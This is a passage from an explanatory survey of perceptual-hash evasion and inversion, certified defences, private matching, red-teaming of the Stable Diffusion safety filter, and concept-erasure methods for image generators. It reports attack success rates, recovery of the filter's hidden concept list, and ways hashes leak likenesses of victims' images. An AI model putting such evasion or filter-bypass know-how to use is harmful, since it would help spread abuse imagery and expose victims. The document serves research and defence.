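PhotoDNA is a clear exception to the paper's conclusion, and an appendix limits the claim to "some" hashes, such as PDQ and NeuralHash. The two studies do disagree about PDQ, mostly because they allowed different numbers of queries. According to Madden and colleagues, the earlier study, by Jain and colleagues, allowed up to 8 million queries per picture, 1,600 times as many as theirs. With that many queries and the same limit of 0.10 on visible change, Jain and colleagues evaded PDQ for 73% of pictures, even though they had to change slightly more of the hash (35% of its digits).

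The definition of successful evasion matters almost as much. Madden and colleagues chose a distance of 30% because most pairs of different pictures lie further apart than that. But an evader only needs to cross the platform's threshold. If a platform declared a match only up to a distance of 10%, the altered copies in their tests would have evaded PDQ for 64% of pictures.

The realistic query limit depends on where the hash runs. Someone with a copy of the function on a phone or laptop can query it as often as the hardware allows, but someone who has to upload each attempt to a platform gets far fewer tries and usually learns only whether the picture stayed up. Neither study tested uploading to a platform, since both let testers read the full hash after every query. Madden and colleagues explain that slow software limited them to 5,000 queries, so that number does not reflect any platform's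 rule. To interpret a claim that testers did or did not recover an erased concept from a generator, a reader likewise needs to know how many attempts the testers had, what they could see, and what they counted as a recovery.

Madden and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to small random changes in the hashes, which make it harder to learn from each query. They propose adding more by flipping a tenth of the digits at random. This cut the best result against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27% at the 30% mark, but left it at 99% or more at the two lower marks. The flips also use up part of the threshold for honest copies, and they do nothing against someone who computes hashes on a private copy of the function.

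PhotoDNA's secrecy no longer prevents white-box attacks. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes a function whose output was identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. Evasion and collision tests using this function succeeded in close to 100% of cases. Evaluations that assume PhotoDNA's design is secret therefore assume a weaker adversary than platforms now face.

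### Training a hash to stay within bounds

Success rates like these cover only the methods people have tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the decision, however the change was made. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained what they describe as the first perceptual hash with such a guarantee.

CertPHash is a neural network that learns to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ. To certify it, a program takes a range of possible values for each pixel and tracks those ranges through the network. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a single input between −1 and 2. The first layer doubles it, giving a range from −2 to 4, and then replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving 0 to 4. The next layer multiplies by 3, giving 0 to 12, and the last multiplies by 4, so every output must fall between 0 and 48. For a real hash,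 if the whole output range stays within the matching threshold, no change within the allowed pixel ranges can break the match.

In an ordinary network these ranges grow so fast that they soon prove nothing. CertPHash therefore makes narrow ranges part of the training goal:

$$L = L_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda L_{\text{collision}} + \mu L_{\text{func}}$$

Training reduces the total $L$. The first term measures how far the worst allowed change could push a picture's hash from its target. The second penalises the network when the worst allowed changes could bring the hashes of two different pictures within the threshold. Without it, the network could satisfy the first term by giving every picture the same hash. The third keeps the ranges stable early in training and then fades out. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between the terms.

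On 64-by-64-pixel photographs, the version of CertPHash trained on PhotoDNA hashes was certified against evasion for 100% of test pictures when every colour value could change by up to 8 of 255 levels. The figure was 0.01% for a network trained in the usual way against simulated attacks. Changes of about 9 levels, slightly beyond the guarantee, evaded CertPHash for 1% of pictures and an ordinary network for 89%.

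The guarantee against collisions is narrower. The calculation is so demanding that Yang and colleagues could do it only for a small network on handwritten digits, where 95% of cases passed. CertPHash also recognised rotated, cropped and recoloured copies better on average than PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash, but this was a test result, not a guarantee. Because CertPHash is a new hash, a platform that adopted it would need someone with access to the original images to recompute the whole list.

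### Randomized smoothing

DualShield adds a guarantee to an existing hash without retraining it. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, combine two measures: one changes how the platform compares pictures, and the other changes a picture before its owner publishes it. The comparison uses randomized smoothing, a technique that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. For one upload and one listed picture, it works as follows:

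1. The program adds faint random noise to both pictures. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.10, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.
2. It hashes the two noisy pictures and records whether they match.
3. It repeats this 100 times with fresh noise and takes the majority answer as its decision.
4. It makes another 5,000 comparisons to estimate how often noisy versions give that answer. To be cautious, it uses a figure $p$ that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
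5. If $p$ is above one half, it calculates the radius within which the decision cannot change:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A share of 84% gives about 1, so the radius is about 0.1. A share of 97.7% gives a radius of 0.2, and 99.86% gives 0.3.

The formula holds because the noise turns each upload into a cloud of nearby pictures. Altering the upload by an amount $\|\delta\|$ moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the share of matches cannot collapse at once. The worst possible case is a flat boundary directly in the path of the change. Even then, the share of matches after the change is at least

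$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $R$. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the hash works or how the adversary found the change.

The settings also cap the radius. Even if all 5,000 comparisons match, the cautious estimate of $p$ is 99.86%, so $R$ cannot exceed 0.2993. DualShield reaches that maximum for seven of the eight hashes tested, and 0.2987 for NeuralHash. Because nearly all the radii are at the maximum, we cannot use them to tell which hash is more robust. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum only to about 0.36. More noise would raise it faster, but would also make more true copies fail to match.

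### What DualShield achieves

The second measure, hardening, makes a small calculated change to a picture before publication. This shifts the picture's hash so that slightly altered copies still match it by a comfortable margin. Anyone who later downloads the picture gets the hardened version, so any attempt to evade matching has to start from that version.

Sun and colleagues tested eight neural hashes on 300 pictures each. The table shows averages over three limits on how much the adversary could change a picture.

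| Version | White-box attacks that succeeded | Black-box attacks that succeeded | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hash | 98.6% | 20.6% | None for most |
| With smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| With smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

The size limits allow typical changes of about 11, 26 and 52 brightness levels. With both measures, white-box success averaged 0.09% at the smallest limit, 4.6% at the middle one and 30.8% at the largest, where it reached 60% for NeuralHash. Pictures changed up to the largest limit were visibly degraded. The black-box tests stopped at 1,500 queries per picture, fewer than Madden and colleagues allowed, so the 1.3% does not apply to an adversary with unlimited queries. Sun and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

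The averages also make the method look slightly better than it is. Two of the eight hashes are versions of CertPHash. One of them, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, so it is useless for finding copies, however well it resists evasion. Yang and colleagues had trained C-PDQ on handwritten digits, which may explain its failure on photographs. The other version matched about 6% of unrelated pairs. Without these two hashes, white-box success averages 58% with smoothing alone and 16% with both measures.

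Sun and colleagues checked only 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures per hash, so even a result of no false matches is weak evidence here. A hash with that result could still falsely match one unrelated pair in 700, which would mean more than a thousand false matches for every upload checked against a list of a million entries.

For known illegal images, though, the main obstacle is that hardening has to happen before publication. That suits a news agency or photographer who wants to trace copies of their own work, but nobody can harden an abuse image that is already circulating. Only smoothing remains for those images, and it is much less effective, since NeuralHash with smoothing alone still failed in 71% of white-box tests.

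Smoothing is also awkward for a platform that receives hashes instead of images, because the program adds noise to the listed picture too. The platform would need either the picture itself or hashes of noisy versions of it. Even if it reused the same noisy copies of an upload for every entry on the list, it would have to compute 5,100 hashes per upload to obtain the certificate.

### What a radius of 0.3 covers

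The certified radius measures the total change to a picture, so its meaning depends on the picture's size. Sun and colleagues used colour pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values in all. If an adversary spreads the change evenly, each value can move by

$$\frac{0.2993}{\sqrt{786{,}432}} \approx 0.00034$$

That is 0.09 of a level on the usual scale of 255 levels. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it can't hold a change that small. Changing every value by one level, which no one would notice, produces a total change of about 3.5, almost twelve times the radius.

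An adversary can also concentrate the change. The guarantee covers either a one-level change to about 5,800 of the values (less than 1% of them) or a single pixel brightening by up to 44 levels, but not a single pixel turning from black to white.

The smallest changes in the attack tests were more than 130 times the certified radius. The low success rates in those tests are useful evidence, but they come from particular attacks that the guarantee does not cover. CertPHash certifies a much larger even change of 8 levels for every value, but only on very small pictures.

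Neither guarantee covers cropping or rotation, which move pixels to new positions and so can change nearly every pixel value by a large amount while the picture looks much the same. Smoothing can also make a hash worse at recognising these ordinary edits. At the mildest settings tested, the original NeuralHash recognised every cropped or rotated copy. With smoothing alone it missed 24.5% of the cropped copies and 21.8% of the rotated ones, and with hardening added it missed 26.7% and 14.2%. Another hash, SSCD, originally missed 2% of lightly cropped copies, but missed 79% with both measures. A platform that sees far more casually cropped copies than skilled evasion could therefore catch fewer copies after adopting these measures.

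## What a stored hash reveals about the image

Even a hash that matches all the right copies can reveal something about the original picture. Recovering information about an image from its hash is called inversion. In the eight-digit example, anyone who knows how the hash works can place the digits 11011000 back on the grid to see which squares of the bicycle photo were brighter than average, which gives a very crude black-and-white picture. Real hashes are longer and harder to read, but they also have to record something about how a picture looks, or similar pictures would not get similar hashes.

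A stored hash could reveal different amounts about an image. Full reconstruction would return the original picture, a blurred likeness would show roughly what was in it, and a category guess would give only the kind of picture, such as a portrait or a landscape. Full reconstruction from the hash alone is impossible in general because too many pictures share each hash. A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 32,768 bits and a PhotoDNA hash takes up 1,152, so on average $2^{31{,}616}$ such pictures share each possible hash. A program that produces a detailed picture from a hash therefore fills in most of the detail from what pictures usually look like.

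### Hashes that victims submit

Inversion matters most where people submit hashes of their own intimate images. Take It Down, run by NCMEC, serves people who were under 18 in the picture. StopNCII, which Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, serves adults. With both services, the user's device computes the hash, and the picture never leaves the device. The service then shares the hash with participating platforms. According to NCMEC (2026), these platforms can use it to detect copies and remove them or limit their spread.

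ABC13's *National nonprofit continues helping teens scrub deepfakes or nonconsensual explicit images* reports more than 227,000 hashes for Take It Down since 2022, and the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* reports two million images for StopNCII. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) treats StopNCII's database as the standard for other databases to meet.

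Many of these pictures have never been public. Someone who submits a hash because of a threat may be giving dozens of companies information about a picture that only one other person has seen. StopNCII sends existing hashes to new partners as they join, according to its *FAQ*. Users can withdraw a case, but companies that already have the hash may keep using it. StopNCII hashes videos with MD5, which preserves nothing of how a file looks. However, it suggests that users also submit a few screenshots of the video, which get perceptual hashes.

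Neither service needs the user's name to create a hash, so a leaked list would not contain the names of the people in the pictures. The harm would depend mostly on whether someone could recognise a person from a likeness.

### Likenesses from PhotoDNA

Microsoft has long said that a PhotoDNA hash is "not reversible" and "cannot be used to recreate an image", and its *How we use technology to detect harmful content* still makes the same claim about "the original images". A hash can't be used to recreate an exact copy, but a reader could easily take Microsoft's claim to mean that a hash reveals nothing about the image.

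For some years there was little evidence about how much a stored hash reveals. Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* cites a 2019 evaluation by Nadeem and colleagues, in collaboration with Microsoft, which concluded that PhotoDNA resisted attempts to classify images from their hashes. That result covered only guessing an image's category, not reconstructing the image. In 2021, after a working copy of PhotoDNA had leaked, Athalye used hashes to produce what he calls thumbnail-quality reproductions, which showed rough faces and body shapes. Their colours were guesses, because PhotoDNA discards colour.

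The program worked best on pictures like those it was trained on, though one trained on everyday scenes could still produce a face. A program trained only on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces whatever the hash came from. A convincing face therefore doesn't prove that the original showed that face, or any face. A better image generator could make the result sharper, but the added detail would come from the generator, not the hash.

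Deryck and colleagues, who reproduced PhotoDNA's calculations, also recovered rough shapes, and they think this disproves the claim that the hashes are irreversible. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of their attacks work on the current version, according to the security news site CyberInsider. It is unclear from the report whether inversion is one of them.

### Recovered faces and how to score them

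Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple hash much like the bicycle example. They also confirmed that Take It Down uses PDQ. They hashed only public photographs of celebrities' faces. Using cheap hardware, they turned these hashes back into pictures that showed hair colour, hair length, face shape and some of the background, though none matched the original perfectly. They conclude that platforms should treat perceptual hashes as almost as sensitive as the images themselves.

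They scored each recovered picture by hashing it and counting how many digits matched the hash of the original. The table shows the scores from two of the hashes they used.

| Recovered from | Average agreement, by aHash | Average agreement, by PDQ | Best agreement, by PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 71.9% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 67.2% |
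| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 69.5% |

These percentages overstate how much of each image was recovered. Two unrelated pictures agree on about half of their PDQ digits by chance, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of the image's features were correctly recovered, as Hawkes and colleagues interpret it. The average picture recovered from a PDQ hash agreed with its original on about 140 of 256 digits, compared with 128 expected by chance. Even the best one differed on 78 digits, so it would not have matched its original at a threshold of 70, the lowest that Jain and colleagues tested. Portraits also share a common layout, so an average face would probably score above 50% against any of them. Hawkes and colleagues give no such score for comparison.

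The sample pictures are better evidence than the scores, because people can notice a resemblance that PDQ misses. But the researchers did not test whether anyone could pick out the right person. NCMEC tells users on its website that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". The evidence better supports saying that a hash may reveal a blurred likeness, but not the picture itself. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 and had received no reply when they wrote the paper.

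### One set of scores, two conclusions

Two versions of a study by Madden and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about whether hashes protect privacy. The earlier version, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024), reported that an image can be reliably reconstructed from its hash if the kind of image is known. The later version, whose evasion tests the previous section described, found that hashes protect privacy sufficiently.

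The table gives the average structural similarity between recovered and original pictures, where identical pictures score 1. The scores for handwritten digits and celebrity faces are the same in both versions. The later version adds a third collection, of varied photographs, which the researchers had to convert to black and white to get meaningful results.

| Hash | Length in bits | Handwritten digits | Faces | Varied photographs (later version only) |
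|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 | Could not process them | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Madden and colleagues say that inversion failed on the varied photographs. They also apply a stricter test to the faces, and say that even the best results could not be matched to the right person. This was apparently their own judgement, since they describe no recognition test. So the two versions differ mostly in what counts as success. In the earlier one a likeness is enough, while the later one requires a recognisable person or a meaningful picture of an unknown kind.

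The later version goes too far in dismissing Athalye's result. It attributes the result to his having used only faces, but he also used everyday scenes and pictures from Reddit, and showed randomly chosen results for the everyday scenes. One program's failure on one collection also does not show that the hash lacks the information. The plain pixel error of pictures recovered from PhotoDNA was only slightly higher for varied photographs (0.14) than for faces (0.13).

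For victims' hashes, the earlier conclusion is more relevant. The later version's reassurance depends on the variety of ordinary photographs, but anyone who obtained StopNCII's list would already know what kind of pictures it contains. Intimate photographs vary more in pose and framing than celebrity portraits, but none of these studies measured how much protection that provides. Guessing an image's category from its hash matters less here, because the service discloses the category, but it would matter more if someone collected hashes of people's ordinary private photographs. Hawkes and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Struppek and colleagues in which guesses from NeuralHash were right up to 52% of the time for certain categories.

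### Why longer hashes reveal more

In both studies, PhotoDNA's hashes, which were the longest, gave some of the best likenesses of the original images. A PhotoDNA hash takes up as much space as a grey picture of 12 by 12 pixels, a PDQ hash as much as a pure black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels, and a 96-bit NeuralHash only as much as twelve grey pixels. The hashes also differ in design, so length may not fully explain why some gave better likenesses than others.

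A simple inequality shows why a hash cannot separate pictures well and reveal nothing about them. If a hash has $k$ binary digits and carries $I$ bits of information about the picture, then

$$-\log_2 P(\text{match}) \;\le\; I \;\le\; k$$

where $P(\text{match})$ is the chance that two unrelated pictures match. The left side is the effective hash length from the discussion of false matches. Suppose a platform with a list of a million entries wants at most one false match per billion uploads. The chance of a false match in one comparison must then be at most one in $10^{15}$, so every hash has to carry at least 50 bits of information about its picture, however cleverly someone designs it.

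Fifty bits can distinguish a huge number of pictures without describing any of them well. Actual hashes are much longer than this minimum, partly because they also have to match altered copies. In the celebrity tests, PhotoDNA's much longer hash had an effective length close to NeuralHash's, but it missed far fewer duplicates. Madden and colleagues recommend shorter hashes for privacy, but a platform that adopts them may miss more altered copies or get more false matches.

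Their defence against evasion is to flip some digits at random, which can also hinder inversion. They report that flipping a tenth of the digits made a recovered face look quite different, but the average scores for varied photographs did not change. Flipping three-tenths cut PhotoDNA's similarity score from 0.41 to 0.21, but in PDQ it would change about 77 digits, so even an untouched copy would fail to match at a threshold of 70.

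### Restricted lists and private matching

The usual protection is to limit who can see the hashes. Ofcom notes that platforms get access to the shared CSAM databases under contract, and StopNCII allows partners to use its hashes only for matching. But contracts do not stop a break-in, and each new partner is another place the list could leak from.

Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. A standard version has each party scramble its entries with a secret number, in such a way that the order of scrambling makes no difference. Here is a toy example with the numbers 5 and 6 as hashes, keeping only the remainder after division by 23:

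1. The user has hash 5 and the secret number 3. The user's device computes $5^3 = 125$, which leaves 10, and sends only the 10.
2. The platform has the secret number 7. It computes $10^7$, which leaves 14.
3. The platform scrambles its own hashes with 7, and the user's device scrambles the results again with 3. A platform hash of 5 also ends up as 14, so it matches. A platform hash of 6 ends up as 4.

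Neither party can feasibly recover the other's hashes when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. If there is a match, the platform learns only the hash of a picture it already holds.

The example also shows why basic private set intersection finds only identical hashes. The hashes 5 and 6 are neighbours, but their scrambled forms, 14 and 4, are not. That was enough for Apple's plan for NeuralHash, which used such a method, but PDQ and PhotoDNA need approximate matching. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (2023) credits Kulshrestha and Mayer with private protocols for both exact and approximate matches. To trace AI-made pictures, *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) instead compares hashes while they are still encrypted, so a leaked database would contain no readable hashes.

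The other difficulty is the resources needed to compare a user's few hashes with those of the billions of pictures that a platform such as Instagram stores. Hawkes and colleagues knew of no protocol that handled such unequal lists and also let a third party such as NCMEC do part of the work, and they left designing one to future research.

In the meantime, they advise users to submit only pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to expect on a participating platform soon. People facing blackmail, whom both services encourage to take part, can still submit pictures under this advice. For them, having the real picture circulate is probably much worse than the risk of a blurred likeness, which someone could produce only after stealing a list of hashes. The advice applies more strongly to someone who wants to submit private pictures purely as a precaution.

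### A secret list of concepts

Developers of image generators have also kept lists secret. The Stable Diffusion model released in 2022 came with a safety filter that checked each finished picture. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, describe how it worked. CLIP turned the picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers reflecting what the picture shows. The filter compared this vector with 17 stored vectors, each made from a word or phrase for an unwanted concept, and blacked out the picture if

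$$\cos(v, c_i) > t_i \quad \text{for any } i \text{ from 1 to 17}$$

Here $v$ is the picture's vector, $c_i$ is a stored concept vector, and $t_i$ is that concept's threshold. The cosine is larger when two vectors point in more similar directions. Unlike a hash list, this filter could react to pictures nobody had seen before.

The filter's code was public, but the developers published only the vectors, not the words behind them. They told the researchers they wanted to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues nevertheless identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two very nearly. All 17 concerned sexual content, and none covered violence or gore. Three more hidden vectors, all for depictions of children, made the filter stricter when a picture came close to one of them. After publication, the researchers learned that the concepts were already listed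 in a public repository that the filter's documentation did not link to.

Hiding the words offered little protection, because everyone who downloaded the model also received the vectors, and only a limited range of concepts could plausibly be on the list. Anyone could also discover that the filter ignored violence by trying the model. The secrecy mainly hurt developers who built applications on the model, because they could not tell from the documentation that they needed a separate check for violent pictures. Outside testing also showed that the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman.

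Rando and colleagues argue that developers should document what a filter covers and publish its known failures. The case for openness is stronger for concept filters than for hash lists, because a list of concepts describes no particular person, while publishing victims' hashes could expose the people in the pictures. Hash lists need review that keeps the hashes private. Vetted experts can check the original images, as they do at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. In 2023, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer proposed ways for the public to verify a private matching system without seeing its list.

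## How a concept is erased from an image generator

Concept erasure changes the generator itself, rather than filtering its finished pictures. A developer who says that Van Gogh's style has been erased from a model may mean that the model no longer produces the style when prompted with his name, that no input can make it produce the style, or that it no longer has what it needs to do so.

### What "erased" can mean for a painter's style

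The claim about the name is the easiest to test. A tester submits prompts such as "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh", and people or an image classifier judge the results. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as complete when no prompt containing the concept's words produces a picture with identifiable evidence of the concept. This definition doesn't cover prompts that describe the brushwork without naming the painter. A model that meets it may therefore have lost only the connection between the name and the style, much as a small edit to an image file prevents an exact match but leaves the picture intact.

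Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, express the goal as a risk:

$$R_{\mathcal{P}}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\phi(M(p))\right]$$

Here $M(p)$ is the picture that model $M$ generates from prompt $p$, and $\phi$ is 1 if the picture shows the concept and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average of $\phi$ over a collection of prompts $\mathcal{P}$. If 3 of 100 harbour prompts still produce a Van Gogh, the risk for that collection is 0.03. The risk has to be near zero on prompts that contain the name to support the claim about the name, and near zero on every possible collection to support the claim about all inputs. Nobody can test every collection.

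Some inputs already contain the style. Suppose a tester gives the model most of *The Starry Night* and asks it to fill in a missing patch. A good model that had never seen a Van Gogh might still continue the surrounding brushstrokes, so a convincing patch doesn't prove the model kept the style.

The claim that a model has lost an ability is about its weights, and the risk formula does not capture it, because a model could retain an ability that no known input brings out. It is hard to decide what a model would have to lose. Van Gogh's style consists of thick paint, short curved strokes and strong blues and yellows, and other painters used all of these. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, and whether erasing Munch should leave Van Gogh alone. They give no answer, and note that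 current methods do not offer that much control. The claim is a little clearer for an object such as a French horn, but a model that still draws tubas and trumpets can draw most of the horn's parts.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which later papers routinely use for comparison. It needs the name of the concept but no example pictures. The training program keeps one copy of the original model frozen and adjusts another copy. Whenever the prompt names the concept, the adjusted copy should estimate the noise in a picture as

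$$\epsilon(x,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon(x,c,t) - \epsilon(x,t)\right]$$

All the estimates in this formula come from the frozen copy. The partly denoised picture is $x$, the denoising step is $t$, and the prompt is $c$, for instance "Van Gogh". The noise estimate is $\epsilon(x,t)$ without the prompt and $\epsilon(x,c,t)$ with it, so the difference in brackets is what the words "Van Gogh" contribute. The training target subtracts this contribution, scaled by $\eta$, whereas an ordinary model follows it towards the style.

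For example, if the frozen copy estimates the noise in a single value of the picture as 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 with "Van Gogh", the difference is 0.20. The target is then 0.10 with $\eta = 1$ and −0.30 with $\eta = 3$.

The effect on the finished picture is larger because Stable Diffusion amplifies the contribution of any prompt. It starts from the estimate without a prompt and adds the difference the prompt makes several times over (7.5 times in the paper's tests of image quality). The original model would use $0.30 + 7.5 \times 0.20 = 1.80$. After training with $\eta = 1$, the difference is −0.20, so the painter's name pushes the picture away from his style. The erased model would use $0.30 - 7.5 \times 0.20 = -1.20$ if training left its estimate without a prompt unchanged.

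The target comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a new model in which a picture becomes less likely the more it looks like the concept:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla \log P(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P(x)\right]$$

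In a diffusion model, noise estimates stand in for these gradients, and replacing each gradient with its estimate gives the training target.

ESD has two main versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the picture. ESD-u changes the other weights of the denoising network, which help to form a car even when the prompt doesn't mention one. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x removed his style when the prompt named him, and barely changed other painters' styles. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in many other styles. The researchers recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for content that should disappear whatever the prompt.

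"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" also tested the claim about the name with thirteen participants, who saw five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a further picture was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, works by a similar human artist 3.16 and pictures from ESD-x 1.12. The ESD-x pictures may have scored so far below the similar artist's work because the training target moves pictures away from the style instead of just leaving it out.

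Erasing objects gave less consistent results. A classifier recognised a French horn in 99.6% of the original model's pictures, and ESD-u reduced this to 0.4%. For churches, the figure fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building.

### Unified Concept Editing

ESD changes the weights over 1,000 training updates, whereas Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights directly from a formula, known as a closed-form solution. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the cross-attention layers. In these layers, one matrix of weights turns the numbers representing each word into a key, which determines where in the picture the word matters. Another matrix turns the same numbers into a value, which determines what the word contributes there.

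To erase a painter, UCE makes his name produce the keys and values that the word "art" used to produce. The developer also lists concepts to preserve. For each matrix, UCE finds the new weights $W$ that minimise

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \left\|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*\right\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \left\|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j\right\|^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is the replacement for each one, and $P$ is the list to preserve. The first sum measures how far each erased name is from its replacement, and the second how much the preserved concepts have changed. The solution is

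$$W = \left(\sum_{E} W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\right)\left(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\right)^{-1}$$

This is the matrix version of fitting a straight line to points. The invented example below represents each phrase by one number, which measures how strongly the phrase suggests Van Gogh. The old weights turn a number $n$ into the output $2 + 3n$. The developer wants to erase Van Gogh and preserve Munch and "art".

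| Phrase | Number | Old output | Desired output | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Munch | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Van Gogh | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

No straight line passes through all three desired outputs. The best fit is a flat line at 2.5, which brings Van Gogh close to "art" but moves Munch away from its desired output. If the developer leaves Munch off the list, the fit gives Van Gogh exactly 2, and Munch also drops to 2. Real models use hundreds of numbers per word, which leaves much more room to move one painter without moving another.

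There is still a limit to how many concepts can be erased before image quality suffers. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. With up to 100 erased, pictures of ordinary scenes stayed about as good as before. With 500 erased, quality collapsed. The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to work well. Conflicting demands on the same weights, as in the table, could also explain the collapse. Kim and Qi describe a later method, EMCID, that combines a closed-form update with some training and handles more than 1,000 edits.

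*Empty SPACE* (2026), a successor to UCE, repeats the closed-form update several times and produces a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero. It also describes an extra term in the UCE formula that helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse in the solution exists.

UCE erased objects more effectively than ESD-u when prompts named the object. After erasure, a classifier still recognised the object in an average of 2.6% of UCE's pictures, compared with 12.6% of ESD-u's. For churches, UCE reduced the rate to 8.4%.

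### Changing the text encoder

TEA, short for Text Encoder Alignment, trains only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and leaves the denoising network unchanged. Farashah and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a harbour at dusk by Van Gogh" and "a painting of a harbour at dusk". To erase a painter, they had a language model write 20 prompts for images in the painter's style and five harmless counterparts for each.

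Training then alternates between two steps:

1. A small classifier learns to tell, from the encoder's output, whether a prompt contained the concept.
2. The program adjusts the encoder so that the classifier mistakes prompts with the concept for harmless ones. A second term in the training goal keeps the output for harmless prompts close to what the original encoder produced.

If the outputs for both kinds of prompt become indistinguishable, the denoising network can't treat them differently. Farashah and colleagues prove a bound:

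$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d$$

Each classifier in a given set flags some share of concept prompts and some share of harmless prompts. The term $d$ is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any classifier in the set. If the best classifier flags 60% of Van Gogh prompts and 50% of harmless ones, $d$ is 0.2. In that case, if harmless prompts produce a Van Gogh 1% of the time, Van Gogh prompts can produce one at most 11% of the time.

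The bound covers only prompts like those in the two collections, and an adversary can write other kinds. It also requires a set of classifiers rich enough to track the denoising network's responses. The paper estimates the separation with a linear classifier on averaged outputs, which could miss differences that the network still uses. The theory therefore explains why the method should work, but it does not give a numerical guarantee like that of certified robustness.

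TEA aligns the encoder's output for every word, not just for the painter's name, because the encoder mixes information between words. In "a Van Gogh harbour", the output for "harbour" also contains information about "Van Gogh". The CLIP encoder passes this information only to later words, while T5, another encoder that newer generators use, also passes it to earlier ones.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, change even less. Their method, HiRM, adjusts only the first of the CLIP encoder's processing blocks. Earlier research had traced visual attributes such as style to that block. But the first block holds something like a loose bag of features, many of which other concepts share, and attempts to scramble its output directly had damaged unrelated pictures. HiRM therefore judges the result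 at the last block, where the features have come together into a meaning. For a prompt that contains the concept, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t - k\, r_t\right\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of word positions, $h_t$ is the last block's output at position $t$, $r_t$ is the new direction for that output, and $k$ sets its size. One version of HiRM uses random directions. Another uses the output for a broader category, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". On a benchmark of 51 styles, a classifier no longer recognised the erased style in 95.5% of pictures with random directions and 96.2% with the broader category.

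### Avoidance and destruction

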